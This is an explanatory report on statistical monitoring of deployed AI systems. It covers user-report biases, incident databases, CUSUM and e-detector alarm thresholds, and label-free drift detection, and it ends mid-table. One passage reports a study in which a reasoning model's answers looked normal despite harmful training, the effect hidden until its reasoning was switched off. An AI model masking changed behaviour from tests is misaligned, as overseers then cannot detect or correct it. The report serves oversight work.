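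Publicity can have a similar effect. Suppose a newspaper runs a story linking the assistant to stopped medicines, and 60 people who were harmed months earlier now report it. The harm now appears in 100 of 1,060 reports, or 9.4%, and the ratio rises from 4 to 9.4 although the assistant hasn't changed. Analysts can check when the reported conversations took place. If most of the new reports describe conversations from before the story, and the rate in the logs is steady, publicity is the likely explanation. The new reports may still be true, in which case the earlier count was too low.

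In aviation, too, a rise in reports after a crash is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of air accidents and incidents, cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which accidents in American commercial aviation helped to predict later voluntary reports. It also cites evidence that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even though such accidents became less frequent.

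Comparing reports from similar groups can help. *Adverse event enrichment tests using VAERS* (2020) compared the live flu vaccine with the inactivated one and found that the live vaccine was associated with more respiratory problems. Both groups had chosen a flu vaccine, so they were probably more alike than people who received unrelated vaccines, but they could still have differed in age or health.

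### Testing for groups with too many reports

Reports can also show which people are having the most trouble with a system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. They repeat the comparison after every report and flag a group once there is strong evidence that it sends more than β times its expected share.

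A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. The two effects multiply:

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per harmful event divided by the average number. Suppose teenagers are 5% of the invented assistant's users but send 15% of the reports, three times their share of users. If they report twice as readily as average, their relative risk is only 1.5. More generally, if no group's relative reporting exceeds b, a correctly flagged group has a relative risk of at least β/b. The administrator can't work out b from the reports alone, so they have to assume a value or investigate how people report.

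The version of the test that Dai, Gradu and colleagues prefer works like a series of bets. Suppose again that teenagers are 5% of users, and set β to 2, so that the test looks for evidence that they send more than 10% of the reports. Start with a stake of 1. In a simplified version, each report from a teenager multiplies the stake by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If teenagers send exactly 10% of the reports, the average change is

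0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

so the stake doesn't grow on average and is unlikely ever to become very large. If they send 30%, it typically grows by about 13% per report. With 29 groups and an accepted 10% chance of ever flagging any group wrongly, the test flags a group when its stake reaches 29 / 0.1 = 290. In this example that would take about 48 reports. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

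The test assumes that the administrator knows each group's share of the population and has chosen the groups in advance. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently from a stable mix of people. A video that persuaded thousands of teenagers to report would break that assumption. The test also detects only differences between groups. If an update raised everyone's rate of harm from 8 to 12 in 10,000, each group's share of the reports could stay the same, and the test would not detect the increase. The administrator therefore also has to monitor the overall rate.

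### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they arrived. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The test found the right groups, since researchers already knew by the time of this analysis that young men faced a higher risk.

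Live monitoring would have been harder. The people doing it would have needed a reason to look at myocarditis, although doctors' case reports in early 2021 might have supplied one. They would also have needed the number of vaccinated people in each age and sex group. The researchers had separate figures for age and sex and estimated the number in each group by multiplying them, which assumes that the proportion of men was the same at every age.

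Their second test used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated reports. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about which refused applicants would report. The table gives average results for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who is most likely to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of first group flagged |
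|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthier finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weaker finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Setting a higher β made the test much slower. In the first row, one of the 100 runs had flagged nobody after 40,000 reports. The researchers suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without collecting new data.

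When applicants with weaker finances were the most likely to report, the test raised an alarm sooner, but the first group it flagged was usually less badly affected. The group that over-reported most sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harmful refusal. With b at 2.7 and β at 1.2, the formula guarantees only that a flagged group's relative risk is at least 0.44, so the group could be safer than average. The good result therefore depended on patterns in this dataset. It also doesn't prove discrimination, because a lender can have other reasons to refuse someone with a healthy debt ratio.

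### How many cases go unreported

Drug safety provides some of the best measurements of under-reporting, because researchers can compare voluntary reports with cases they find by following patients. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number found per 10,000 doses in an active study.

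According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even very serious reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, staff submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary this much, a monitor can't estimate the total number of reactions by multiplying its reports by a standard number.

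A low reporting rate would matter less if it stayed the same. If people report 6% of the invented assistant's harmful conversations, 800 a day produce 48 reports, and 1,200 produce 72. But 800 would also produce 72 reports if the reporting rate rose to 9%. Drug data have the same problem. Between 1998 and 2005, the number of serious reactions reported to the American drug regulator rose 2.6-fold, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. This comparison allows for the growth in prescriptions, but it can't show whether drugs became more dangerous or people became more willing to report.

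People also stay silent because they fear the consequences. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece described fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits aviation's reporting systems to a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason for punishment. The Greek interviews suggest that this culture doesn't reach every pilot. A nurse who relied on the invented assistant's advice about a patient's medicine might have similar fears, so the form should explain who will see her report.

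### Estimating what two sources miss

If two sources find cases independently, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose the assistant's logs reveal 200 harmful cases in a month, users report 50, and 10 cases appear in both sources. The logs contain 10 of the 50 reported cases, or 20%. If they also contain 20% of all cases, there were

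200 × 50 / 10 = 1,000

The two sources together found 200 + 50 − 10 = 240 different cases, so they missed 760.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 matches. With 6 matches it would be about 1,670, and with 15 it would be about 670. A few matching errors can therefore change it substantially. For example, if reviewers fail to recognise a reported conversation in the logs because the user gave the wrong date, the estimate will be too high.

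It also fails if the sources are not independent. Suppose there really are 1,000 cases, 200 severe and 800 mild. The logs find 60% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, which still makes 200. Users report 20% of the severe cases and 1.25% of the mild ones, which still makes 50. But the same severe cases tend to appear in both sources, so there are now about 25 matches. The formula gives

200 × 50 / 25 = 400

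and the monitor concludes that it missed 175 cases when it really missed 775. Dependence can also run the other way. If the company contacts everyone whose conversation it flags, those people may see no need to report. That would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

Estimating severe and mild cases separately would solve the problem in this example, since the two estimates would be 200 and 800. But the mild estimate would depend on a single match. Separate estimates would also miss cases that neither source can find, such as when a conversation was never logged and the user doesn't connect his illness to the assistant.

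*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, which combines official records from several countries, considers using this kind of estimate to measure what it missed but rejects the idea because the comparison lists were already among its sources. The same problem arises when comparing two AI incident databases that both rely on the news. Both are likely to miss harms that no journalist covers, so a large overlap would make them look more complete than they are.

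### What AI incident databases hold in 2026

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, whose editors combine news reports about the same event into a single numbered incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of over 750 incidents, and the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The entries include deepfake scams, invented legal citations, robotaxi crashes and lawsuits over chatbots' alleged role in suicides. They can help a monitor discover kinds of harm that it might otherwise omit from its reporting form.

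Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident IDs for May to July 2026. The previous two roundups gave 109 for February to April and 108 for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about manipulated media around its election and searched for earlier cases. Other entries describe events from years ago. The increase therefore doesn't show that harm rose in the summer, and Atherton warns against using clusters like the Kosovo one to measure how often harm occurred.

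The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a much larger collection, with about 17,000 entries in mid-September 2026. Software selects the entries from the news and labels them. They include hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. One recent entry is a speech in which the head of an Australian bank warned about job losses. The two collections differ tenfold in size partly because they count different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident.

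An entry also gives little information about how many people were affected. The AI Incident Database assigns one incident number to a voice-cloning scam against one family, and one to the report that Discord's moderation software wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, warns against assuming that equal numbers of records mean equal numbers of people affected.

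Even with a fixed definition, a count depends on the amount of use, the rate of harm per use and the chance that someone records the harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. Suppose use triples, the rate of harm halves and the chance of recording rises by a third. The count then doubles, although each use has become safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the databases can't measure risk without data on use and reporting rates. It proposes that panels of experts combine the incidents with other evidence to judge what phase a problem has reached.

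The gaps in coverage are systematic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist or a regulator. It warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a distinct event to report.

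Classifying incidents by severity adds another source of error. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts rated the harm in 10 incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tracker uses language models to classify the whole database, and several models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had initially agreed with each other. This makes automatic classification practical, but matching the experts' initial agreement is a low standard for detecting a trend in severity.

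Companies have better information about many incidents, including transcripts and numbers of users. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing it. A written account of how a product hurt someone could be used as evidence against its maker. Legal duties to report, where they exist, cover only the most serious cases. McGregor notes that many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make products safer, but outsiders would still learn about incidents mostly from the news.

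## Setting alarm thresholds

Counts of harmful conversations, like survey answers and user reports, rise and fall by chance, so someone has to decide how large a rise should set off an alarm. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 20,000 of the invented assistant's conversations each day, and confirm an average of 16 harmful ones before the update and 24 after it. If all the harm occurs in conversations about stopping a medicine, as in the earlier example, reviewers could get the same averages by reading 200 of those conversations, which would take 10 hours of reading a day instead of 1,000.

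If harmful conversations occur independently, the daily count before the update has a standard deviation of 4, the square root of its average of 16. A count of 24 or more will then occur about once every 27 days even if nothing has changed.

### Why repeated significance tests fail

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level is designed to be used once. An analyst who applies it to each new day's count will get a false alarm every 20 days on average, and has a 79% chance of at least one in a 30-day month. If the analyst instead re-tests the accumulated total each day, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 19% by the tenth test and approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

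Customary limits can be worse when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors, which compare new data with a reference sample, for 30 simulated days on a dataset about adults' incomes. The data did not drift, so every alarm was false. One detector, the population stability index, sorts values into bins and adds up the differences from the reference. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days when each held 200. With ten bins and a batch of 50, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 for a single feature. The usual limit is 0.2, and the dataset has 14 features, so at least one is likely to exceed the limit by chance.

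Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests, substantially reduces false alarms from the other detectors. But the paper's full tables show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so the paper is poor evidence for that conclusion.

Statisticians usually judge a continuous monitor by two averages. The average run length is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful change and the alarm. In 1971, Gary Lorden became the first to work out how short the worst-case delay can be for a given average run length, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). Raising the alarm limit lengthens both the average run length and the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated series whose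 average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to notice on a plot. With one limit, the monitor detected the rise after 60 more observations. Halving the limit would have sped up detection but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

### The simple control chart

The Shewhart chart, which factories have used for almost a century, raises an alarm when a single reading is too far from the baseline:

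alarm if count > average + k × standard deviation

With k = 3, the limit for the invented assistant is 16 + 3 × 4 = 28. On an ordinary day, the count has a 0.22% chance of exceeding 28, which gives a false alarm about once every 457 days. After the update, the chance rises to 17.7% a day, so the chart takes 5.6 days on average to detect the change.

The chart works well for large jumps but is slow to detect small ones because it ignores earlier days. For example, five consecutive counts of 26 would not trigger it. If the average rose only to 20, the chart would take about 29 days to detect the change.

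### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from day to day. For each observation X it uses the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(X), the logarithm of the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. The chart keeps a sum W:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ℓ(X))

The sum stays near zero before the change, when ℓ(X) is negative on average, and climbs afterwards, when ℓ(X) is positive on average. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not build up a deficit that would delay detection of a real change.

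For independent counts that average 16 before the update and 24 after it,

ℓ(X) = X × ln(24/16) − (24 − 16) = 0.4055X − 8

Dividing by 0.4055 gives a rule simple enough to apply by hand. The sum changes each day by that day's count minus 19.7, but never falls below zero. The table shows the rule applied to a week of invented counts.

| Day | Harmful conversations | Change in the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
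| 1 | 18 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14 | −5.7 | 0 |
| 4 (update) | 23 | +3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 26 | +6.3 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 21 | +1.3 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 28 | +8.3 | 19.2 |

Setting the alarm to go off when W reaches ln(365), or 5.9, guarantees an average of at least 365 days between false alarms. Measured in conversations, this limit is 5.9 / 0.4055, or about 14.6. The chart therefore alarms on day 7, while the Shewhart chart would not have alarmed at all that week.

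The standard approximation for the detection delay is

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ℓ(X) after the change. Here D is 0.4055 × 24 − 8 = 1.73, which gives a delay of 5.9 / 1.73, or roughly 3.4 days. The approximation ignores how far the sum overshoots the limit on the last day, and allowing for that gives about four days. Overshoot also makes the guarantee cautious, and the true average between false alarms is probably several years. The CUSUM is therefore both faster than the Shewhart chart and less prone to false alarms in this example. Each day saved prevents about 400 harmful conversations if the company withdraws the update as soon as the alarm sounds.

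Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the average run length, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one a year to one in ten years adds only 1.3 days. Small changes take longer to detect. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 16 to 20 needs about 13 days, but the Shewhart chart still needs more, at 29.

The designer has to choose which change to look for, and the monitoring specification already includes one, a rise of 4 per 10,000. If the count rose only to 18, the chart designed for 24 would usually stay near zero, because 18 is below 19.7. Xie and colleagues report that a slight variant of the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its false-alarm rate. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

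### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A company that knows when it released an update can ask whether the rate is higher than 16 from that day on. It can use a betting test, like the one for groups that send too many reports. Start with a stake of 1 and each day multiply it by

1.5^X × e^(−8)

A day with 24 harmful conversations multiplies the stake by 5.6, and a day with 16 multiplies it by 0.22. If the true average is still 16, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks. If the update has raised the average to 24, the stake should reach 20 after about 1.7 days, by the same approximation.

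The test takes much longer to detect a change that comes later. After 100 quiet days, the stake is so small that it would need about 87 days at the new rate just to get back to 1. Restarting the test at every release avoids this, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the date of the change is unknown, the monitor can add a new stake of 1 every morning and let the earlier ones run. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and its total R follows

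R(new) = (1 + R(old)) × 1.5^X × e^(−8)

While nothing changes, the expected total after n days is n, because n stakes have gone in and none grows on average. An alarm set at 365 therefore takes at least 365 days on average to go off. This also explains the CUSUM's guarantee, because the CUSUM in effect follows only the largest single stake, which can't exceed the total and so can't reach 365 sooner.

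Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this reasoning to data whose exact distribution is unknown. An e-detector is a running quantity whose expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is at most the expected time elapsed. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods for many such problems with a proven limit on the frequency of false alarms.

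A rule with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that alarms on day 1 with probability one half, and otherwise on day 729, has an average run length of 365 days. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-detectors cannot behave this way. If an e-detector's alarm limit is b, the chance of a false alarm by day t is at most t/b, so a limit of 365 keeps the chance to about 8% in the first 30 days.

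A regulator might want a stricter guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often delays detection. One way to meet the limit is to divide a single stake among all possible starting days, giving day k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). A change on day 365 would then take about 8.5 days to detect, compared with 3.4 for the CUSUM. The average run length is usually a more practical standard for a monitor that will run for years and can recover from a false alarm.

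### Small groups and many charts

Now suppose the update doubles the harm, but only in a group with 2% of the conversations. The total count rises from 16 to 16.32, and the main chart is very unlikely to detect the increase. A separate chart for the group is based on only 400 conversations a day. Its average count rises from 0.32 to 0.64, D is 0.124, and detection takes about 48 days. By then the group would have had almost 800 extra harmful conversations.

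Reviewers can shorten the delay by oversampling the group. If they read 4,000 of its conversations each day, the average rises from 3.2 to 6.4 and detection takes 4.8 days. They could keep the total at 20,000 by reading 16,000 conversations from everyone else. A 50% rise in harm outside the group would then take 4.3 days to detect instead of about 3.5, which is a small increase compared with the more than 40 days saved in the group.

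Each new group also needs its own chart for every indicator. With 20 indicators and 25 groups, there are 500 charts, and if each produces one false alarm a year, the team will face about 1.4 false alarms a day. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) warns that monitoring subgroups requires a correction for multiple testing, and that it is unclear how much statistical power would remain.

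The answer depends on how many false alarms the team can investigate. If it can handle one a week across all 500 charts, each chart can have one false alarm every 3,500 days. By the same approximation, the delay becomes 4.7 days for the main chart and 66 days for the small group without oversampling. If it can handle only one a year, the delays are 7 days and 98 days.

The team can divide its false-alarm budget unequally among the charts. Suppose it allows one false alarm a year and gives half of that to the main chart. The main chart's delay falls from 7 days to 3.8, while the small group's rises only from 98 days to 104. It makes sense to give larger shares to the most serious harms and to the charts that cover the most people.

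Another option is to keep the sensitive charts and confirm each alarm on a fresh sample. If the second check wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, 500 false alarms a year become 25. The fresh sample is essential because retesting the same conversations would repeat the coincidence that caused the alarm. Reading the second sample adds to the delay, so the team may want to act on the most serious harms before the second check is complete.

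### Baselines that are wrong or keep moving

All these guarantees depend on the baseline. One week of data contains about 112 harmful conversations, so the estimated daily average has a standard error of about 1.5. If the company sets its chart for an average of 16 and the true average is 17.5, the guaranteed interval between false alarms falls from 365 days to about 31. Eight weeks of data reduce the standard error to about 0.5, but an estimate that is 0.5 too low still reduces the guaranteed interval to about 150 days.

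The calculations also assume independence. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers this hard to justify for deployed language models, because users respond to earlier answers and companies change the system. Suppose reviewers sampled users instead of conversations, and every affected user had two harmful conversations that day. The average count could still be 16, but harmful conversations would arrive in pairs, and the guaranteed interval would fall to the square root of 365, or about 19 days. Counting affected users instead of harmful conversations would solve this. Sampling conversations at random would also separate most pairs, but it would not help when a news story affects thousands of users at once. A sensible check is to run the chart on several months of old data and count the alarms.

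Seasons cause a more predictable problem. If winter illness raises the expected count from 16 to 20 every January, the unadjusted CUSUM will alarm after two or three weeks on average. To detect a 50% rise above a changing baseline, the daily rule becomes

add count − 1.233 × the count expected that day

On a day with an expected count of 20, the chart subtracts 24.7. A new assistant has no data from a previous January, so its first seasonal adjustment will be a guess. Adjustment can also hide recurring harm. If more people receive dangerous advice every winter, the chart will treat the increase as normal, so the fixed ceiling in the specification should apply to the unadjusted count.

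Re-estimating the baseline can hide harm in the same way. Suppose the company recalculates it from the latest eight weeks, four of which came after the update. The baseline becomes 20 because it now includes harm caused by the update, and the chart subtracts 24.7 each day. The true average is 24, so the sum tends to fall.

A baseline that moves every day can miss a slow rise, just as a month-by-month comparison can. If the rate rises by 1 per 10,000 a month, as in the earlier example, the average daily count rises by 2 a month and is only about 1 above the mean of the previous 30 days. That difference is well within the CUSUM's allowance, so the chart would probably not raise an alarm. If the baseline stayed at its original 16, the sum would normally reach its limit in about eleven weeks.

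In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the same difficulty in simulated groups of AI agents that learned from each other. Charts with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms when the agents picked up new information as intended. Rolling limits avoided these alarms but could miss an agent that became harmful gradually. Helm and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

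A company could run both kinds of chart for the invented assistant. The rolling chart would detect sudden changes, while the fixed one would show how far the system had moved since the last period reviewers judged acceptable. The company should reset the fixed baseline only after reviewers have found out why the count rose and the panel that wrote the specification has approved the new level.

### Repeated queries to a deployed model

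Outsiders who can't read conversations can regularly send a model the same query and use a control chart to detect changes in the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this every hour for more than four months with 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software sends requests to a model. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, and compared each result with the mean and standard deviation of a running window of 100 results. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

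Monitoring at this scale requires strict alarm limits. With a limit of three standard deviations, about 550,000 hourly checks would produce some 700 false alarms on average if the noise were normally distributed. Two providers declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, so it is hard to know how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, and even a confirmed change in probabilities might be harmless.

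*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures behaviour more directly, with questions on topics such as whether a model accepts being shut down. It starts with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to find out how much apparent drift is noise. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. That is roughly precise enough to detect the rise in harmful answers from 8% to 12% on the invented assistant's fixed prompts, but far too coarse for a random sample of all its conversations.

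Kaplan's preliminary experiment also illustrates the risk of using one overall score. Training on harmful advice shifted some kinds of behaviour, but the average over seven kinds did not change. In the main experiment, a model that reasoned before answering gave seemingly normal answers even when three-quarters of the medical advice in its extra training was harmful. The effect of that training was clear when the model's reasoning was switched off. Regular tests should therefore cover every setting that customers use. Kaplan tested only two small models, so the size of these effects in larger ones is unknown.

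### Monitoring with few labels

The charts so far have relied on reviewers to label each case with its correct classification. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that methods for tracking a model's error rate need such labels. Without labels, engineers use substitutes such as the model's own uncertainty or a second model.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many produced by another AI model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

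error rate = AI-estimated rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − AI-estimated rate) on labelled cases

The part in brackets corrects for classifier error. The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that the average error rate since the start exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The method that combined both kinds of data raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. In an image-recognition test, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the same two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800. Another method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the test.

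The AI labels saved a little time, and better labelling models saved more. The main experiments used a limit of 25% on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is lenient for a system with many users.

Averaging from the start also makes late changes hard to detect. If the invented assistant ran for a year at 8 harmful conversations per 10,000 and then rose to 12, the average would take another year to pass 10. To avoid this, the company would have to restart the average at each update. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a betting test to look for violations as they occur and gives limits on how long detection takes under some conditions.

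Some methods are designed to ignore harmless changes in the data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the inputs change, but the model may still predict their risk well. WATCH runs one betting test on the inputs alone and another on how unusual the model's errors are. When the first test detects a mild shift, the second adjusts to it. In simulations, this adjustment prevented an alarm for a shift towards young adults, but WATCH still raised one for a shift to much older patients and for a new infection that was severe in children. WATCH still needs data on which patients developed sepsis, so its speed depends on how quickly those diagnoses arrive.

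### Monitoring without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which uses disagreement between predictions in place of labels. During training, the model learns a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one. Engineers then draw many alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. They repeat this on familiar data to establish a normal range for that rate. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the rate on new cases exceeds the 90th percentile of the rates recorded on familiar data.

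The table shows how often D3M detected a real decline in performance when given 10, 20 or 50 new cases. Detectron, an older method, needs the original training data and further training while the system is in use.

| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
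| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue images | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M worked well on the tissue images and poorly on the heart records, where it detected fewer declines when given 20 cases than when given 10. Its results there also varied widely between runs, a shortcoming that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. On hospital records from later years, where the model's performance had barely changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

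The 90th percentile allows a 10% chance of a false alarm at each check, or about one false alarm every ten days if a hospital checks daily. A hospital that wanted only one a year would need a much stricter limit, and D3M would then detect fewer real declines. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method designed for continuous use, which uses estimated errors in place of true ones and calibrates its threshold to control false alarms.

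No label-free monitor can detect every harmful change. Suppose doctors discover that stopping a certain medicine suddenly is far more dangerous than they had thought. If the invented assistant's users keep asking the same questions and it keeps giving the same answers, the monitor has no change to detect. Showing that the old answers have become harmful requires new labels or data on what happened to the patients.

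## Working out whether the system caused the change

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days of going home. The model flags 1,000 patients as high-risk, and 400 of them would return if nobody intervened. Nurses follow up all 1,000, which halves the risk, so only 200 return. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who do return, falls from 40% to 20%. A control chart would raise an alarm, although the model is the same and the patients are better off. (These figures are invented.)

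Engineers could then make things worse by retraining the model on the new records. It would learn that these patients have a 20% risk and might stop flagging them. The nurses would stop following them up, and 400 would return again.

Harmful predictions can also look more accurate, as the bank's did in the first section. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts readmission models with models that predict death. If 60 of 100 flagged patients would have died with full treatment, but doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction and 90 die, the model's precision rises from 60% to 90%.

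### Other explanations for the same figure

A precision of 20% doesn't prove that follow-up works. The hospital would also see 200 returns if follow-up did nothing and the model had begun to flag healthier patients. An ageing population could raise the number of returns, and several causes can act at once. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents the mix of causes with a weight from 0, when the change in the data comes entirely from the deployed model, to 1, when it comes entirely from outside. The hospital has to estimate this weight.

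The fault may also lie in the data the system receives. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how software produces the data, and notes that current data-quality alerts do not show whether a problem affects the model. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, engineers can convert last year's results to the new units and run the model on them. If its predictions get worse, the change of units is at least part of the problem. This test takes little work, so it makes sense to run it before any experiment on patients.

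### Why ordinary records may not give the answer

A model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) that this can make it impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

For example, let x be a borrower's debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the bank's risk score equal x. In the records, the chance of default is 0.5x. Debt alone might account for all of that, or debt might contribute 0.3x and the score 0.2x, because the bank charges more interest to borrowers with higher scores. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however many borrowers there are, because borrowers with the same debt always have the same score.

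Adding a small random amount r to each score would show whether the score itself affects default. The chance of default stays at 0.5x if only debt matters, but becomes 0.5x + 0.2r if the score matters too. Small adjustments require large samples, however. If the score does matter and a coin toss sets r to +0.05 or −0.05, borrowers with x = 0.5 would default at rates of 26% and 24% respectively. The bank would need about 7,300 of these borrowers with each adjustment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

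Cut-off points can help without added randomness. Suppose the hospital follows up patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more. Patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only those at 31% get a nurse. A sudden drop in returns to hospital at 30% would measure the effect of follow-up, though only for patients near the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe a third possibility, in which the deployed model is a more complicated function of the features than the one describing their direct effect on the outcome.

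All three approaches require the organisation to store each prediction along with the outcome. They also assume that a prediction affects only the person it concerns, so they would miss the effect on a relative who falls into debt because that person was refused a loan.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

Feng and colleagues work through the hospital problem in detail. In their version, a clinician sees a patient's predicted risk and either books a five-day follow-up appointment or does not. The model predicts two risks for each patient, one with follow-up and one without. The question is whether those predictions remain accurate, and Feng and colleagues consider three criteria for deciding that:

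1. The model's average accuracy stays above a set floor. Here accuracy means the share of patients predicted to return who would return, and the share predicted to stay well who would stay well, under each of the two options.
2. The same figures stay above a floor in each of several groups named in advance.
3. For no kind of patient is the predicted risk more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance.

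The hospital can check each of the three criteria on patients assigned to follow-up partly at random or on patients whose clinicians decided freely about follow-up, which makes six procedures.

| Criterion | With random assignment | With clinicians' own choices | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
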